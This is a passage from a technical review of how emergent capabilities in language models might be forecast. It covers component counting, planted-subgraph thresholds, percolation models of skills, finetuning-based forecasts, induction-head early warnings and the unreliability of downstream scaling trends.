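The assumption that components arrive independently fits less well. Baherwani and colleagues followed ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a task that requires repeating a sequence, all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned it. The time of success varied between seeds but came earlier on average in larger models. When the capability appeared, several attention heads had changed since the previous checkpoint, including one that now attended to the preceding token and another that now copied. Transplanting the new attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the capability. The checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart, so the heads may have formed one after another within that gap, but they did not arrive independently over the whole of training.

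Dependence between components can greatly raise or lower the threshold, even if each component still has probability p. If the ten components of the first toy capability always arrive together, a run has all of them with probability p, and p_c falls from 0.933 to 0.5. This is below q, so even the lower bound fails. In the third capability, if the 100 alternatives for each part arrive together while different parts stay independent, the alternatives don't help, and p_c rises from 0.070 to 0.9993. The first-moment bound still holds under dependence, but only if p^|S| is replaced by the actual probability that a run acquires all of S, which someone would have to measure.

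A forecaster also needs to know the minimal sets. For real capabilities, neither these sets nor the list of components is known. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that scholars have named thousands of language skills and that trained models have undoubtedly found many more. Mistakes in the list can change a forecast greatly. In the third toy capability, q is close to 1 divided by the number of alternatives for each part. If there are 1,000 alternatives rather than 100, q is ten times lower, which at α = 0.2 changes the compute estimate by a factor of 100,000.

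Finally, a network may be large enough for a capability that its training never finds. On Zhao and colleagues' addition task, the first successful runs appeared with two attention heads per layer, or with three layers, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Baherwani and colleagues showed this gap using artificial tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew. In one, each output bit depends on a few of the input bits. With 32 input bits, their transformers failed to learn patterns of medium density but could learn very sparse and very dense ones. A transformer normally learns a 16-bit version in sudden jumps, but when they nudged its attention towards the correct pattern, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The main obstacle was finding the pattern, and counting the networks that contain a solution does not measure how hard that search is.

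### Recovering a hidden graph

Learning differs from waiting for a structure to appear at random, because the data contain something to find. *Sharp thresholds in inference of planted subgraphs* (Mossel, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem of this kind and locates its transitions by counting. Someone hides a random copy of a known graph H among n vertices and adds the edges of a random graph G(n,p) as noise. An observer sees the combined graph and tries to tell which edges belong to H, which gets harder as p rises.

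For some graphs H, the observer can recover almost every edge of H just below a critical p and almost none just above it. To find out when the drop is this sudden, Mossel and colleagues refine the expectation threshold for graphs. For each fraction x, they define ψ(x) as the largest p at which some subgraph containing at least a fraction x of the edges of H has an expected count of exactly 1 in the noise. At x = 0, every subgraph with an edge is allowed, and ψ(0) is p_E as Kahn and Kalai defined it in 2006. The main theorem covers graphs that have many more than v log v edges on v vertices and no small part that is much denser than the rest. For these graphs, the drop is sudden exactly when ψ(x) tends to the same value for every x strictly between 0 and 1, and that value is the critical p.

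To see why, suppose the condition fails because a subgraph J with half the edges of H has a much higher threshold than the others. Then there is a range of p in which the noise contains no copy of J but has many ways to complete the hidden J to a copy of H. The observer can find J but can't tell which completion is the true one.

The count has to leave out subgraphs that contain only a small share of H's edges. Let H consist of one complete graph on 2k vertices and k separate complete graphs on k vertices, where k = log n. The complete graph on 2k vertices has an expected count of 1 at p close to 1/e ≈ 0.37, so p_E is at least about that. But that graph contains a negligible share of H's edges, and the collapse comes at 1/e² ≈ 0.14.

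This result has no logarithmic gap. The location is correct up to a factor that tends to 1, because the observer's score is the fraction of edges recovered, and the last few edges hardly affect it. Perfect matchings, which the main theorem does not cover, show the difference. A random graph contains one only at an average degree of about log n, but noise hides a planted one once the noise's average degree is much larger than a constant, because the noise only has to contain something close to a perfect matching. Whether counting can predict where a capability will appear may similarly depend on whether the capability needs all its parts or only most of them.

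Mossel and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for a sudden collapse when the hidden object is a subset of an arbitrary finite set, but every version of their result assumes an observer with unlimited time. If the noise is a random graph with p = 1/2 and n = 1,000,000 vertices, that observer can recover a hidden complete graph on about 2 log₂ n ≈ 40 vertices. The known fast algorithms need one with on the order of √n = 1,000 vertices. Perkins describes a similar pair of predicted thresholds for detecting communities in a random network, one for when the data contain enough information and one for when efficient algorithms can succeed. Training uses a limited amount of computation, so the threshold for efficient algorithms is more relevant to it.

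### Skills as a random graph

Arora and Goyal applied random graphs directly to language models. In their theory, understanding a piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a large set. A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts involving that skill for which it answers comprehension questions correctly. Its competence at a pair of skills is the same share, measured over texts that involve both.

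The argument takes an empirical scaling law as given and does not analyse training. Under this law, the model's excess loss (the part that does not come from the unpredictability of language itself) falls by roughly half when the number of parameters and the amount of data both rise tenfold. The argument also assumes that mistakes in understanding fall in step with this loss. It then joins texts in pairs. A joined text involves k random pairs of skills and is about twice as likely as a single text to contain a mistake. Once the rate of mistakes has halved, joined texts are as reliable as single texts were before, so the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for pairs.

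Another tenfold increase gives sets of four skills, and a third gives sets of eight. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so each doubling of the set size takes about 100 times more compute, and sets of eight take about a million times more than single skills. These figures are upper limits on the compute needed, because the theorem guarantees a minimum level of competence. They are also only relative, since the theory does not predict when single skills appear. Arora and Goyal note that it also cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a particular area such as mathematics or finance.

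Competence in this theory rises gradually. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) gets a sharper rise by treating the skills themselves as the vertices of a random graph. A model can combine two skills if a path of learned links connects them. Once skills have more than one link on average, a giant component forms. It contains a fraction γ of the skills, where γ = 1 − e^(−dγ) and d is the average number of links per skill. The model can do a task that requires m skills if all of them lie in the giant component, which has probability γ^m. For ten skills, this is about 0.5% at d = 1.5, 10% at d = 2 and 54% at d = 3. A benchmark that mixes tasks of different difficulty averages many such curves, so its score rises more smoothly.

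The formation of a giant component is called percolation. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested a percolation forecast on trained transformers in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024). They invented a language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, both divided equally into ten classes. An entity can have only properties from its own class. The training text shows only some of the permitted entity-property pairs, and the model has to infer that others are permitted.

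They represent the training data so far as a graph that joins each entity to the properties it has appeared with. With |E| entities and |K| properties, a giant component forms after about √(|E||K|) different pairs, roughly 4,000 in this language. From then on, most entities and properties of the same class are connected through chains of pairs, even if they have never appeared together. The number of different pairs in the data grows with training steps, so the step at which the model starts to generalise should be proportional to √|K|.

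When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, |K|, the transition for judging which properties fit an entity came after a number of training steps proportional to √|K|. But the transition for unscrambling sentences about those properties scaled as |K|^1.5, and with 1,800 entities the exponent was close to 2. They have no explanation for this. Quadrupling the number of properties therefore delays the first capability by a factor of 2 and, if the exponent is 1.5, the second by a factor of 8, although both depend on the same graph.

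The successful forecast was also about how the transition moves when the language changes, not about the training step at which it happens. The researchers had designed the language's structure themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, still discusses percolation among the solvable models of emergence, alongside the quanta model.

### Forecasts from measurements

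Other researchers, instead of counting components, measure models that lack the capability and look for signs that it is close. The best-known early attempt is *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They found that finetuning, which is additional training on examples of one task, makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. To forecast where the jump would occur without finetuning, they measured its position for several amounts of finetuning data, fitted a curve, and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

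They fitted the curve on checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of training loss) of the true position. To test how early the method works, they then withheld the stronger checkpoints. It could still locate the jump using models trained with 4.3 times less compute for MMLU, 3.9 times less for GSM8K (school mathematics), 2.3 times less for CoLA (grammatical judgements) and 1.9 times less for CommonsenseQA.

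Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check. Even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing on the programming benchmark APPS. They estimated that a larger model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They note that looking ahead by a factor of 4 in compute is far short of the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for capabilities that smaller models already had to some degree. It is also much less than the factor of 49 by which counting misses the third toy capability. But their method needs no list of components, and the forecasts that could be checked were for real language models.

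Two papers from 2026 achieve much greater precision in much smaller systems. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction depends on an earlier-forming attention head that looks at the previous token. Once that head's score passed a fixed level, induction followed after a median of 975 steps. Runs in which the head formed sooner also tended to show induction sooner (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

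Howe then fixed the forecast in advance at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was correct for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten in a new artificial language. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay, so the figure of 975 steps does not apply generally. The ratio was more stable, and across 80 runs the alarm came after about 84% of the time that induction took to appear. The alarm therefore gives a precise warning, but only once the run is well under way.

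The previous-token head is a cover with one element, because every run that developed induction had it. A cover gives a necessary condition, and Howe built a case in which this one is not sufficient. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the head also formed in all ten runs where induction could not develop, so the simple rule raised ten false alarms. Howe removed them by also requiring a slight improvement in copying behaviour at the same time.

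*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) forecasts when a network will be able to use a rule, without relying on warning signs from the training run. The networks are linear and learn facts about invented worlds, where one step of a relation z always leads to the same place as a step of x followed by a step of y. Each network learns 16 such rules without seeing all their consequences. Every training fact is a linear equation, and together the equations determine how quickly each combination of the network's parameters settles. Rydel used these equations and the initial weights to calculate when each rule would become usable. Across three network depths, with 3,200 cases each, the median error was zero, and at least 98.8% of the forecasts were within 25 passes through the data of the actual time.

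The theory also identifies rules that the facts leave undetermined, which no amount of further training on the same facts would settle. In one such case, adding a single fact let two- and three-layer networks answer every withheld question, compared with about 3% without it. So the number of facts matters less than which facts they are. Rydel needed the complete training data and the initial weights to make these forecasts. For the deeper networks, the calculation involves solving the averaged training equations numerically, which is close to simulating the run.

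### Trend lines

Most forecasts extend a curve through the results of existing models. This works well for training loss but less well for individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data and found that performance followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, after a suitable transformation. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

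Some of this irregularity comes from changes in training data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), training loss predicts capability well across different architectures and sizes as long as the data stay the same, but less reliably when developers change the data, as they regularly do between generations of models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained to predict the curves, because performance improves with scale on some tasks, worsens on others, and does both in turn on still others.

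A trend line requires models that already perform above chance. If every existing model fails a task completely, the curve is flat and doesn't show where it will rise. The main attraction of counting is that it would not have this limitation. But it requires the minimal sets, which researchers have so far had only for systems they built themselves.
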